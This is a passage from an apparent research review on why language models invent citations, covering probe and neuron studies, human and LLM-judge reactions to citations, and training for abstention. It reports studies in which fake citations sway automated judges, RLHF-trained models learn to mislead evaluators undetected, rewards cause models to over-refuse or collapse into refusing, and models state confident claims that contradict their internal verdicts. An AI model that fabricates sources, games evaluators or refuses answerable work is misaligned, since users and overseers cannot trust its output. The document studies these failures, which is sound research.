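In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026; not the *LegalCiteBench* team) combined a large recall test with measurements inside a model. They asked nine open-weight models for references on 50 computer science topics, in batches of 5, 10 and 15 and in eight citation styles, and got about 108,000. They checked each field against OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, and used GPT-5.4-mini with web search to settle doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93 percent of the verdicts in a sample of 200.

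The table gives the percentage of correct entries for six of the models in batches of 15. "Base" means the model had only pretraining.

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Journal or conference | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 10.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 26.6 | 17.7 |
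| Qwen3-30B, post-trained | 9.1 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 29.2 | 18.8 |

Author lists were the least accurate field in all nine models, as they were among the real papers that Topaz and colleagues examined. The two versions of Qwen3-30B had similar scores, so post-training changed little of what that model could recall. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen2.5-32B that developers trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. It recalled authors about as well as the original, but its accuracy on DOIs fell from 53.5 to 18.8 percent.

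Qwen2.5-32B got more DOIs right than titles, which is odd because a DOI is an arbitrary code. The checking procedure may be responsible. It looked up the DOI first, so a working DOI from an unrelated paper could count as correct and make the title count as wrong.

Accuracy also fell as the researchers asked for more references. The base version of Qwen3-30B got 57.1 percent of titles right in batches of 5 and 32.5 percent in batches of 15. Across the models, the first two references in an answer were the most reliable, and errors rose sharply at the third. This supports the suspicion that a fixed quota makes models keep producing references after they run out of works they can recall.

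Citation style had no statistically significant effect on error rates, which differed by less than four percentage points between the eight styles in every field. This fits the distinction between frame and slot, since moving a comma or a year doesn't help a model recall an author. However, the models had to return every reference in JSON with the same five fields, so they may never have written out the different styles in full. All eight styles also call for much the same information. The test therefore does not contradict *PhantomFill*, where the important difference was whether a form had room for "insufficient evidence".

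### Detecting invention with probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B to predict whether a given field of a reference was wrong. They fed the finished references back into the model with a tag around each field, recorded the activations for each token in the field, and trained a separate probe for each field and each of the model's 64 layers. They tested the probes on topics that were not in the training set.

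A probe detected errors in the citation field it was trained on with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92. On a different field, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to chance. For example, a probe that could detect invented authors was nearly useless for titles or DOIs. The researchers conclude that the model represents errors separately for each field, though probes for Mistral-Small-24B transferred better between fields.

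If this is right, Qwen2.5-32B has no general signal that a reference is fake. But the probes may also have learned clues specific to each kind of text, such as surnames that models often add by mistake. The results for the year suggest this, because that probe worked best at layer 2, with an AUC of 0.83, and got worse in later layers. The model has done little processing by layer 2, so the probe may have learned only which years are usually wrong.

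The probes also read each field after the model had written it. They show that activations contain information about errors, but not that this information was available before the model generated the words.

Longer texts mix true and invented details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token in such texts, including answers about court cases and answers with references. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label names, dates, citations and similar items as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of the labels in a sample of 50.

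Their training method lets the probe concentrate on the few tokens that matter. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) likewise found that information about an answer's truth is strongest at the exact answer tokens, which correspond to the slots in a citation. *HalluSAE* (2026) found different internal features for wrong numbers and for swapped names.

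The table gives the AUC for two of the models Obeso and colleagues tested, on long factual answers and on short answers to trivia questions.

| Method | Llama 70B, long | Llama 70B, short | Llama 8B, long | Llama 8B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

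Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It worked slightly better than the probe on the smaller model's short answers but much worse on long texts. In a long answer, the model has many legitimate choices about what to mention next, which may lower the probabilities of true details too. Averaging is unlikely to explain the poor result, because the researchers scored each item by its highest-entropy token.

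Even the probe is not reliable. When set to wrongly flag 10 percent of genuine items, it caught about 65 percent of the invented ones in the larger model's long answers. An improved version, which also involved small changes to the model, caught 72 percent.

Probes trained on one model also detected inventions in text from other models, with an AUC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A probe in one model can't measure how uncertain another model was as it wrote, so it must be using something in the text itself, perhaps details unfamiliar to the model processing them. This makes it doubtful that the probes mainly detect the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote the text.

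### Changing the neurons

Probes reveal only correlations, so researchers also change a model's activations to see whether its answers change. Chen and colleagues looked for neurons, the computing units in each layer, whose activity correlated with errors in a particular citation field. They measured how much each of Qwen2.5-32B's 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output and fitted a classifier that used as few neurons as possible. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data. They kept neurons that the classifier selected in more than 60 percent of the runs and that were more active when the field was wrong. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for journals and conferences, and 30 for DOIs.

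They then multiplied these neurons' activity by zero to silence them, or by four to amplify them. As a control, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each row of the table gives one field's accuracy when they changed that field's neurons.

| Field | No change (%) | Silenced (%) | Amplified (%) | Random neurons silenced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
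| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Journal or conference | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Silencing the selected neurons raised accuracy by about six points for titles and authors, but lowered it for years and for journals and conferences. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so six points is about six more correct entries. The comparison with random neurons gave p = 0.062, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

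Amplification did more damage. Chen and colleagues treat it as the clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors, but they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the title neurons also cut accuracy on authors from 17.5 percent to zero and on DOIs from 54.6 to 2.4 percent, which looks more like general disruption than a specific effect on titles.

This method builds on *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which looked for neurons that predict false answers of any kind. It trained classifiers for six models on trivia questions, and the classifiers needed fewer than one in a thousand of each model's neurons. They also worked on questions about things that do not exist, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on these questions was 96.7 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for a classifier that used random neurons, but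 for Llama-3.1-8B it was only 43.1 percent, worse than with random neurons.

Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons promote over-compliance, which means satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. This would help explain why a chatbot supplies cases when someone types "provide case law". The neurons also predicted errors in models that had only been pretrained, so post-training did not create them.

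A later test weakens the case for special hallucination neurons. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two small Gemma models and could again predict false answers. But 19 of the 22 neurons they found in one model had close substitutes, other neurons with strongly correlated activity, and no neuron was found for all three sets of questions. The search could therefore find different neurons with a different sample of data.

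Silencing the neurons also reduced accuracy on trivia questions, from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while silencing random neurons reduced it to 48.2 percent. Silencing neurons that cause false answers should make a model more accurate, or at least no less accurate, but Cavus and colleagues count the drop to 47.2 percent as support for a causal role.

### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

Some internal features appear to affect whether a model answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got everything wrong.

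One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The second responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". In the smaller Gemma model, strengthening this feature raised refusals to almost 100 percent on questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When Ferrando and colleagues stopped the model from using the feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer questions about.

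Ferrando and colleagues found these features with tools trained on the pretrained model, but the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusal to an existing ability to recognize names. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Circuit tracing, a method for following which features activate or suppress others, gives a more detailed picture for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Features that lead Claude to say it can't answer are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. Claude answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. If researchers artificially activate the familiar-name features for Batkin, Claude names an apparently random sport.

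This mechanism can fail for references because recognizing an author is easier than recalling what the author wrote. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The familiar-name features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When researchers suppressed them, Claude eventually declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher, without any intervention.

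The ImageNet paper exists, so this was a misattribution and not a fabrication. The same mechanism could lead to fabrication when a request combines a familiar subject with an obscure source. Airlines, bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention are familiar topics, which may have been enough to start an answer about "Varghese". But no one has traced the features behind a fabricated court case, and the interventions on Claude had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

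### Errors made with high confidence

If a model is highly confident in a wrong answer, its polished text isn't hiding low confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly several times in a row. They then placed each question in a new setting, such as a request from a child working on a school project, and kept the cases where the model gave a wrong answer.

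One study measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the researchers set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still counted as confident. A tool that flags low probabilities would miss these errors.

Post-training made Mistral-7B more confident in its wrong answers. About a fifth of the pretrained version's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The prompts may have caused some of the confident errors, since one setting told the model that guessing was better than not answering. But the same questions produced confident errors in both settings much more often than chance would predict.

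These models knew the right answers, whereas a model that invents a case usually has no right answer to recall. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separate the two situations by sorting false answers according to whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is confident:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has the correct knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
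| Lacks the correct knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

In a test of this division, adjusting the models' activations to encourage true answers corrected up to 22 percent of the errors where the model had the knowledge, but less than 8 percent where it did not. Fabricated citations are usually errors of the second kind, and changing a model's activations cannot supply a docket number it never learned.

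Simhi and colleagues found that models had high confidence in 9 to 43 percent of the errors they made despite having the relevant knowledge. This range is not an estimate for fabricated citations, most of which probably involve low confidence, since invented titles usually change from one attempt to the next. The book that GPT-4 repeatedly attributed to Hillier and Lieberman is an exception, because the model also answered consistently when asked who wrote it. Guo and Li's theory of limited memory also predicts some high-confidence errors.

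A model can contain internal signs of an error even when its output probabilities are high. Simhi and colleagues trained probes specifically on confident errors, and these probes reduced such errors slightly more than general methods did, by 1 to 5 percent. The probes must have used some information that is not in the output probabilities.

### Confidence stated in words

Most users cannot see probabilities or activations, so they have to ask the model how sure it is. The answer is also generated text, and Simhi and colleagues note that models' reports of their own certainty are often unreliable.

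Agrawal and colleagues compared two ways to detect fabricated references: asking the model whether a work existed, and asking who wrote it and comparing the answers. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the direct question was less effective and often failed on plausible titles, such as a survey of a well-known subject. For GPT-4, the two methods were about equally good, with an AUC of 0.887 for the simplest direct question and 0.878 for comparing the authors named.

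GPT-4's stated "yes" or "no" therefore carried useful information, but the score came from the share of "yes" answers in ten attempts. A user who asks once and gets a "yes" can't tell whether the model would have said it ten times out of ten or only six.

A single statement of confidence also fits citations poorly, because some fields can be wrong while others are right. A reader can't learn from "I am 70 percent sure of this reference" that the title is probably right and the third author is probably wrong. An assistant could instead omit only the details it doubts, by leaving out a page number or writing "et al." after the first author.

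## How readers and automated judges respond to citations

How people react to citations partly determines whether anyone catches a fabrication, and it may also influence how often models fabricate. In one common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers like the preferred ones, either directly or with a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict people's choices. If people like to see citations but don't look them up, an invented citation is rewarded as much as a real one. The same problem arises when developers use language models as judges instead of people.

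### Trust in answers with citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations increase trust. In the study, 303 paid participants typed ten questions of their choice into a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. A citation was a number in brackets that revealed a web address when the mouse moved over it. For some participants, the addresses came from a web search on the answer. Others saw random addresses from other people's questions.

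The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was too small to distinguish from chance.

The result for random citations is less clear. After adjusting for age, education and similar traits, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations raised ratings by 0.39 points, but that the increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, which leaves random citations 0.13 points above no citations. According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but the researchers did not test this small difference directly. They did compare answers without citations to answers whose random citations a participant had checked, and found no significant difference.

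The drop in trust from random citations is surprisingly large. "[1]" looks the same whether the address behind it is relevant or random, and participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.77 percent). For these checks to lower the average by 0.27 points, ratings of the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Some of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the people in each group. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the effects look more certain than they are.

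The low rate of checking is the more important finding for fabrication. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 114 never checked one, even though they only had to move the mouse. Looking up a docket number takes much longer. Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, though they may have checked because they already doubted it. Those who uncovered a random citation did not trust later answers any less. However, participants had no stake in whether the answers were right, and a lawyer or researcher has far more reason to check.

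### What people vote for

Votes between competing answers are closer to the data that developers use in training. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on a public website where users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and chose the one they preferred. They analyzed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests:

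P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β·d))

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, d is the difference between their answers in some feature, on a normalized scale, and β is the weight of that feature in people's votes. The number of citations had a β of 0.209. If two equally strong models give answers that differ by one unit on this scale, the answer with more citations should win about 55 percent of the time.

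To test whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare claims with the web pages cited for them in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an answer one unit ahead on either measure should win about 57 percent of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

The irrelevant citations linked to real pages, so they were misgrounded rather than fabricated. A voter who doesn't notice that a page fails to support a claim may also not notice that a journal article doesn't exist, but the study did not test this. The study also shows only a correlation. Answers with many citations may come from models that searched more thoroughly, so voters may have been rewarding the search results. The votes are also noisy. Experts who judged 100 of the same pairs agreed with the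 users 68 percent of the time, excluding pairs that either side called a tie.

Users were slightly more likely to prefer answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for current events. Models trained on these votes would learn to cite more, but not necessarily to cite authoritative sources such as court cases and journals.

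Researchers voted differently on questions about scientific literature. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. The table compares the weights in the two sets of votes.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena, general users | SciArena, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
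| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | Included above |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers gave little weight to the number of citations and penalized bad ones. The comparison is imperfect because the *SciArena* analysis grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so it can't show how researchers reacted to citations that were only irrelevant.

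In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) later analyzed 12,249 of the same votes and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity with the entropy formula that Farquhar and colleagues used for meanings, except that pₖ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source k and the logarithm is to base 2. An answer that cites five papers once each scores 2.32, while one that cites one paper nine times and another once scores 0.47. Hou and colleagues also analyzed 169 comparisons from another collection, ResearchQA, in which people with PhD-level training judged answers to scientific questions.

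The table shows how the chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when an answer's lead in each feature grew by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

Researchers therefore preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. The preference for fewer citations applies when diversity is held constant, so it may largely reflect a dislike of answers that cite the same papers repeatedly. Citing an additional paper could still improve an answer's rating overall, if the added diversity outweighs the higher count. This makes the contrast with Search Arena smaller than it first appears. A preference for diversity could also reward fabrication, because a model that invents references seldom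 gives the same title twice.

Expertise may partly explain why researchers penalized bad citations and general users did not. A specialist may recognize "Li et al. 2025" and know that the paper is about something else, while a general user learns little from a link to an unfamiliar website. It also matters that the researchers could open the papers, but access can't be the whole explanation, because Search Arena's answers linked to web pages too.

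The tasks also differed. In SciArena, both models worked from the same retrieved passages and wrote in plain text, so a longer list of citations didn't mean a model had found more. SciArena's first voters also had an hour of training, and they judged answers in which citations were central to the task. No one has varied expertise, access and task separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

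### Fake citations and automated judges

Authority bias is the tendency to trust a statement more because it appears to come from an authority. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models for it by having them judge pairs of answers, then judge the same pairs again after fake citations were added. In one illustration, the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 comes with a reference to page 143 of an invented book on "Decimal-Comparison".

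| Judge | Same verdict after adding a fake citation (%) | Same verdict when simply asked again (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 92.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5 | 91.5 |

ChatGPT was much less consistent after the researchers added a fake citation, while GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict about as often as it did when asked again without one. The test used only 150 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. Invented books and quotations disrupted the verdicts more than invented web addresses did. This is some evidence that formal, detailed citations affect judges more, although Ye and colleagues suggest that web addresses may have less effect simply because they are short and familiar.

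Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to exploit authority bias by adding citations to answers, but failed. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one attempt, they added genuine references on the general subject to the end of each answer, and the scores fell by 49 percent. In another, they chose five to seven references to suit GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text in a standard academic style, and the scores fell by 48 percent. The judge often described the citations as "unnecessary".

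These findings are compatible. Ye and colleagues' percentages count every changed verdict, including changes against the answer with the fake citation. Their case study describes a judge that openly favored an answer for its citation, but the percentages alone don't show how common this was. The benchmark that Feuer and colleagues used also contains many programming and technical questions, where academic references look out of place, and the judge is instructed to value conciseness. In a legal brief or a literature review, a judge would have less reason to call citations unnecessary.

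A judge that penalizes unwanted citations can still overlook false statements. When Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, with GPT-4o-mini again as the judge, the model's score fell by 13 percent. When they made the answers sarcastic instead, it fell by 96 percent.

A label that names no particular source can also influence automated judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers and compared the verdicts before and after swapping the labels. The judges favored answers labeled as written by an expert, then those labeled as written by a human, then by a language model, and last those labeled as of unknown origin. On a set of creative writing, labeling one text as from 2025 and the other as from 1950 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points towards the text labeled 2025, compared with 4 points for Gemini. The judges' explanations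 often didn't mention the labels, so they may not reveal why a judge preferred an answer.

Newer judges don't necessarily react to citations in the same way. Hou and colleagues tested four open-weight models on the SciArena and ResearchQA comparisons without giving them the sources. On the SciArena answers, all four favored diverse citations more strongly than the researchers who judged those answers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation. On ResearchQA, none significantly penalized mismatches between the text and the reference list, although people did.

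Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists in ResearchQA and left the rest of each answer unchanged. They replaced the publication years with future years or wrong past years, or shuffled the words in the titles. Each change made all four judges less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. They also swapped the web addresses between references, so that each title had the wrong link. This had much less effect, between 2.0 and 4.0 points, and was significant for only two judges.

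Exchanged addresses resemble an error that Topaz and colleagues found, in which a reference combines a real title with an unrelated paper's identifier. The reference looks normal, and only someone who follows the link will discover the error. A shuffled title is visibly wrong, but language models rarely produce one when they invent a reference. The judges were therefore better at noticing visible damage to a reference than the kind of error that models make when they fabricate one.

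Wrong past years lowered the judges' preference by 2.7 to 9.2 points more than future years did, although a paper from the future is obviously impossible. This suggests that their preference did not depend mainly on whether a reference was possible. The judges may have memorized some of the correct years, or the wrong years may have made the sources look out of date, although the same models had no significant preference for newer citations in SciArena.

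Citations also made models reject true claims in tests by Khurana and colleagues. The strength of this effect did not depend on a model's size or general ability, so using more capable models as judges may not solve the problem.

### Recognizing a fabrication

The preference studies above don't show whether people can detect fake citations, because none of them had people judge whether a cited work exists. The closest result is the penalty for mismatches in ResearchQA. A careful reader can spot a mismatch, such as a "[7]" with no entry in the reference list, without opening any source. But an invented article with its own entry passes that check, as "Varghese" would have.

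Length may also make a fabrication more convincing. Search Arena's users preferred longer answers, and Miroyan and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by Steyvers and colleagues, among others. Detail helped persuade Schwartz in Mata v. Avianca. But a preference for longer answers is only indirect evidence, because someone can like an answer for its thoroughness without being more confident that its sources exist.

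Training on people's judgments may make errors harder to spot. Naboulsi describes a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators without being trained to do so. Probes that could detect deliberately misleading answers did not detect the unintended ones. If the same thing happens with references, evaluators could approve more fabrications as training continues, even if the models invent no more than before.

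Automated judges can't make up for careless human readers. Xu and colleagues found that language models are poor at telling valid references from invalid ones. Models are also unreliable substitutes for experts when judging whole answers. The best judge that Zhao and colleagues tested on SciArena, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researchers 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a similar check, two researchers agreed with each other 82 percent of the time.

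### Does preference training reward invented citations?

The studies of readers and judges suggest how preference training might increase fabrication. Evaluators favor answers with citations but seldom check the citations, and training makes the favored kind of answer more common. A model that knows few real sources could earn a higher reward by inventing some, since an evaluator who doesn't check would reward a fake citation every time. Benchmark grading can encourage guessing in a similar way, but it rewards only correct guesses.

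There is good evidence that preference training can improve an answer's appeal without adding knowledge. Feuer and colleagues compared a model trained only on example answers with versions also given one of five kinds of preference training. An automated judge gave the original model a score of 4.4 and the other versions scores between 10.6 and 15.7. On tests of world knowledge, the original model scored 23.2 and the others between 21.3 and 23.6. The comparison didn't measure citations.

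Naboulsi counted citations in answers from three families of open-weight models at each stage of training. After pretraining, the models learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For two of the families, a final stage rewarded answers that a program could verify. The table gives the average number of citations per answer at each stage.

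| Model family | Pretraining only | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

Preference training increased the number of citations by 53 to 75 percent, as the hypothesis predicts. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misgrounded citation rose from 4.8 percent for the pretrained models to 56.7 percent for the final ones, but most of that increase occurred during training on example answers, and the rate then leveled off. Learning to answer in the style of an assistant therefore appears to contribute more to fabrication than learning what people prefer.

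Even the rise at the first stage is hard to interpret. The pretrained version of OLMo 2 included citations in only 5.3 percent of its answers, compared with 76.3 percent for the final version. It fabricated few citations because it rarely cited anything, not because it could tell which sources it knew. Training on examples that contain citations could teach a model to supply them without teaching it to leave them out when it can't recall any.

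Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions about obscure works, where a real citation exists but is hard to remember, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works. This doesn't rule out an effect of rewards, but it gives no evidence of a learned preference for fabricating rather than a general increase in citing.

In another experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on only the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It chose the post-trained models' answers 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An evaluator who only counts citations would therefore favor the models that fabricate more. The reward models that developers use may not behave this way. Of the four judges that Hou and colleagues tested, only Skywork-Critic-70B was trained as a reward model, and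 on the SciArena answers it was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation increase in citations.

These studies do not directly show that preference training raises the rate of invented citations. None of them changed the reward during training, so better compliance with requests for sources remains a possible explanation. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, with one rewarded by evaluators who judge citations by appearance and the other by evaluators who look up every source. If the first copy invented more citations, even after adjusting for how many each copy gave, the difference in rewards would be the likely cause.

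## Training models to admit what they do not know

Researchers have tried to reduce guessing by changing the example answers and rewards that models learn from. Most of their experiments used trivia, mathematics or biographies, so applying the results to citations requires some extrapolation.

### What a model falls back on

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model learns when those answers contain facts it did not pick up in pretraining. It struggles to learn each separate fact, but it can still learn what kind of answer such questions usually get. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

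P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the training signal for example i, either a target answer or a reward, and L is the loss that training is meant to reduce. P is a set of probabilities over answers that stays the same for every question, and P_unf is the one with the lowest total loss. Suppose half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training set have the answer B and half have C. P_unf then gives B and C 50 percent each. When Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on such a set, its predictions moved towards that split as the test questions became less familiar.

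They also fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by asking the pretrained model twelve times and counting the wrong answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model instead said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. They trained a third model on just as many "I don't know" answers but did not match them to the unfamiliar questions. It abstained about equally often on questions it could and could not answer.

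The number of abstentions in the training data matters less than whether they are for questions the model can't answer. This makes a training set hard to reuse across models, because a larger model may be able to answer questions that a smaller one couldn't.

The training set whose answers were all correct still taught the model to make false statements. The same could happen with citations. If an expert writes an example answer with a perfect reference to an obscure case, a model that has never seen the case can't learn much about it from one example, but it can learn to answer such questions with full references. This would fit Naboulsi's finding that most of the rise in fabrication came with training on example answers. Nobody has checked how many references in those examples were unfamiliar to the models, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

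*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar suspected effect at Anthropic. The researchers trained Claude on facts about its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Models that learned the facts from ordinary documents did better on tests of recall and hallucination than models that learned them from questions and answers. The paper suggests that a model trained on answers it doesn't yet know may learn that the assistant habitually makes things up on that subject.

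### Paying a model to abstain

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and receives a reward for each. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In one version, the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, so a guess could never score worse than "I don't know". In the other, abstaining scored zero, so guessing had a positive expected score only when the chance of being right was above 60 percent. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining guessed, and the other abstained.

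It is tempting to go further and pay for "I don't know", but a model can earn that payment without knowing anything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this goes wrong. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to one question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If a correct answer pays r, an abstention pays b, and the model's answers are right with probability p, then answering pays p × r on average. The model should keep answering if:

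p × r / b > 1

One of their tests used a small model that got 70.1 percent of grade-school math problems right when it answered. With r = 1, any reward for "I don't know" above about 0.70 puts the model at risk of collapse. In seven settings, including this one, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. At a low enough ratio, every math run collapsed, so a model that could solve most of the problems answered a fifth of them or fewer.

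This rule may explain a result in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained agents that search for answers. A reward of 0.05 for refusing led an agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9 percent of the time. If a correct answer earned 1, the rule predicts that the agent will collapse into refusing when fewer than 5 percent of its early answers are right, which is possible before it learns to search. Other approaches also failed. Adding refusals to the example answers left the refusal rate at 10 to 13 percent, and adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning from scratch resulted in a 52.2 percent refusal rate.

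A reward can also change a model's behavior on questions it wasn't meant for. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether programs had bugs. A model could either call a program correct, a claim nobody checked, or call it buggy and supply an input that made it fail. When they set the reward for a proven bug at three times the break-even level, the models labeled only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs as correct.

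Their experiments also suggest that confident text can hide what a model has registered. In logic puzzles, they rewarded models for claiming without proof that a conclusion followed from the premises. Some models came to make this claim almost every time, but a probe that the researchers had fitted before this training could still read the right verdict from the activations. By contrast, a model asked for a docket number it never learned has no right answer to hide, though it may still register that it lacks one.

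Rewards can also make refusals more informative. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what information was missing. The model improved at both and still did well on answerable questions. A model trained this way might respond to a request for case law with "I know the rule but can't recall a case that states it", which helps a lawyer more than a bare refusal.

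### Rewarding accurate confidence

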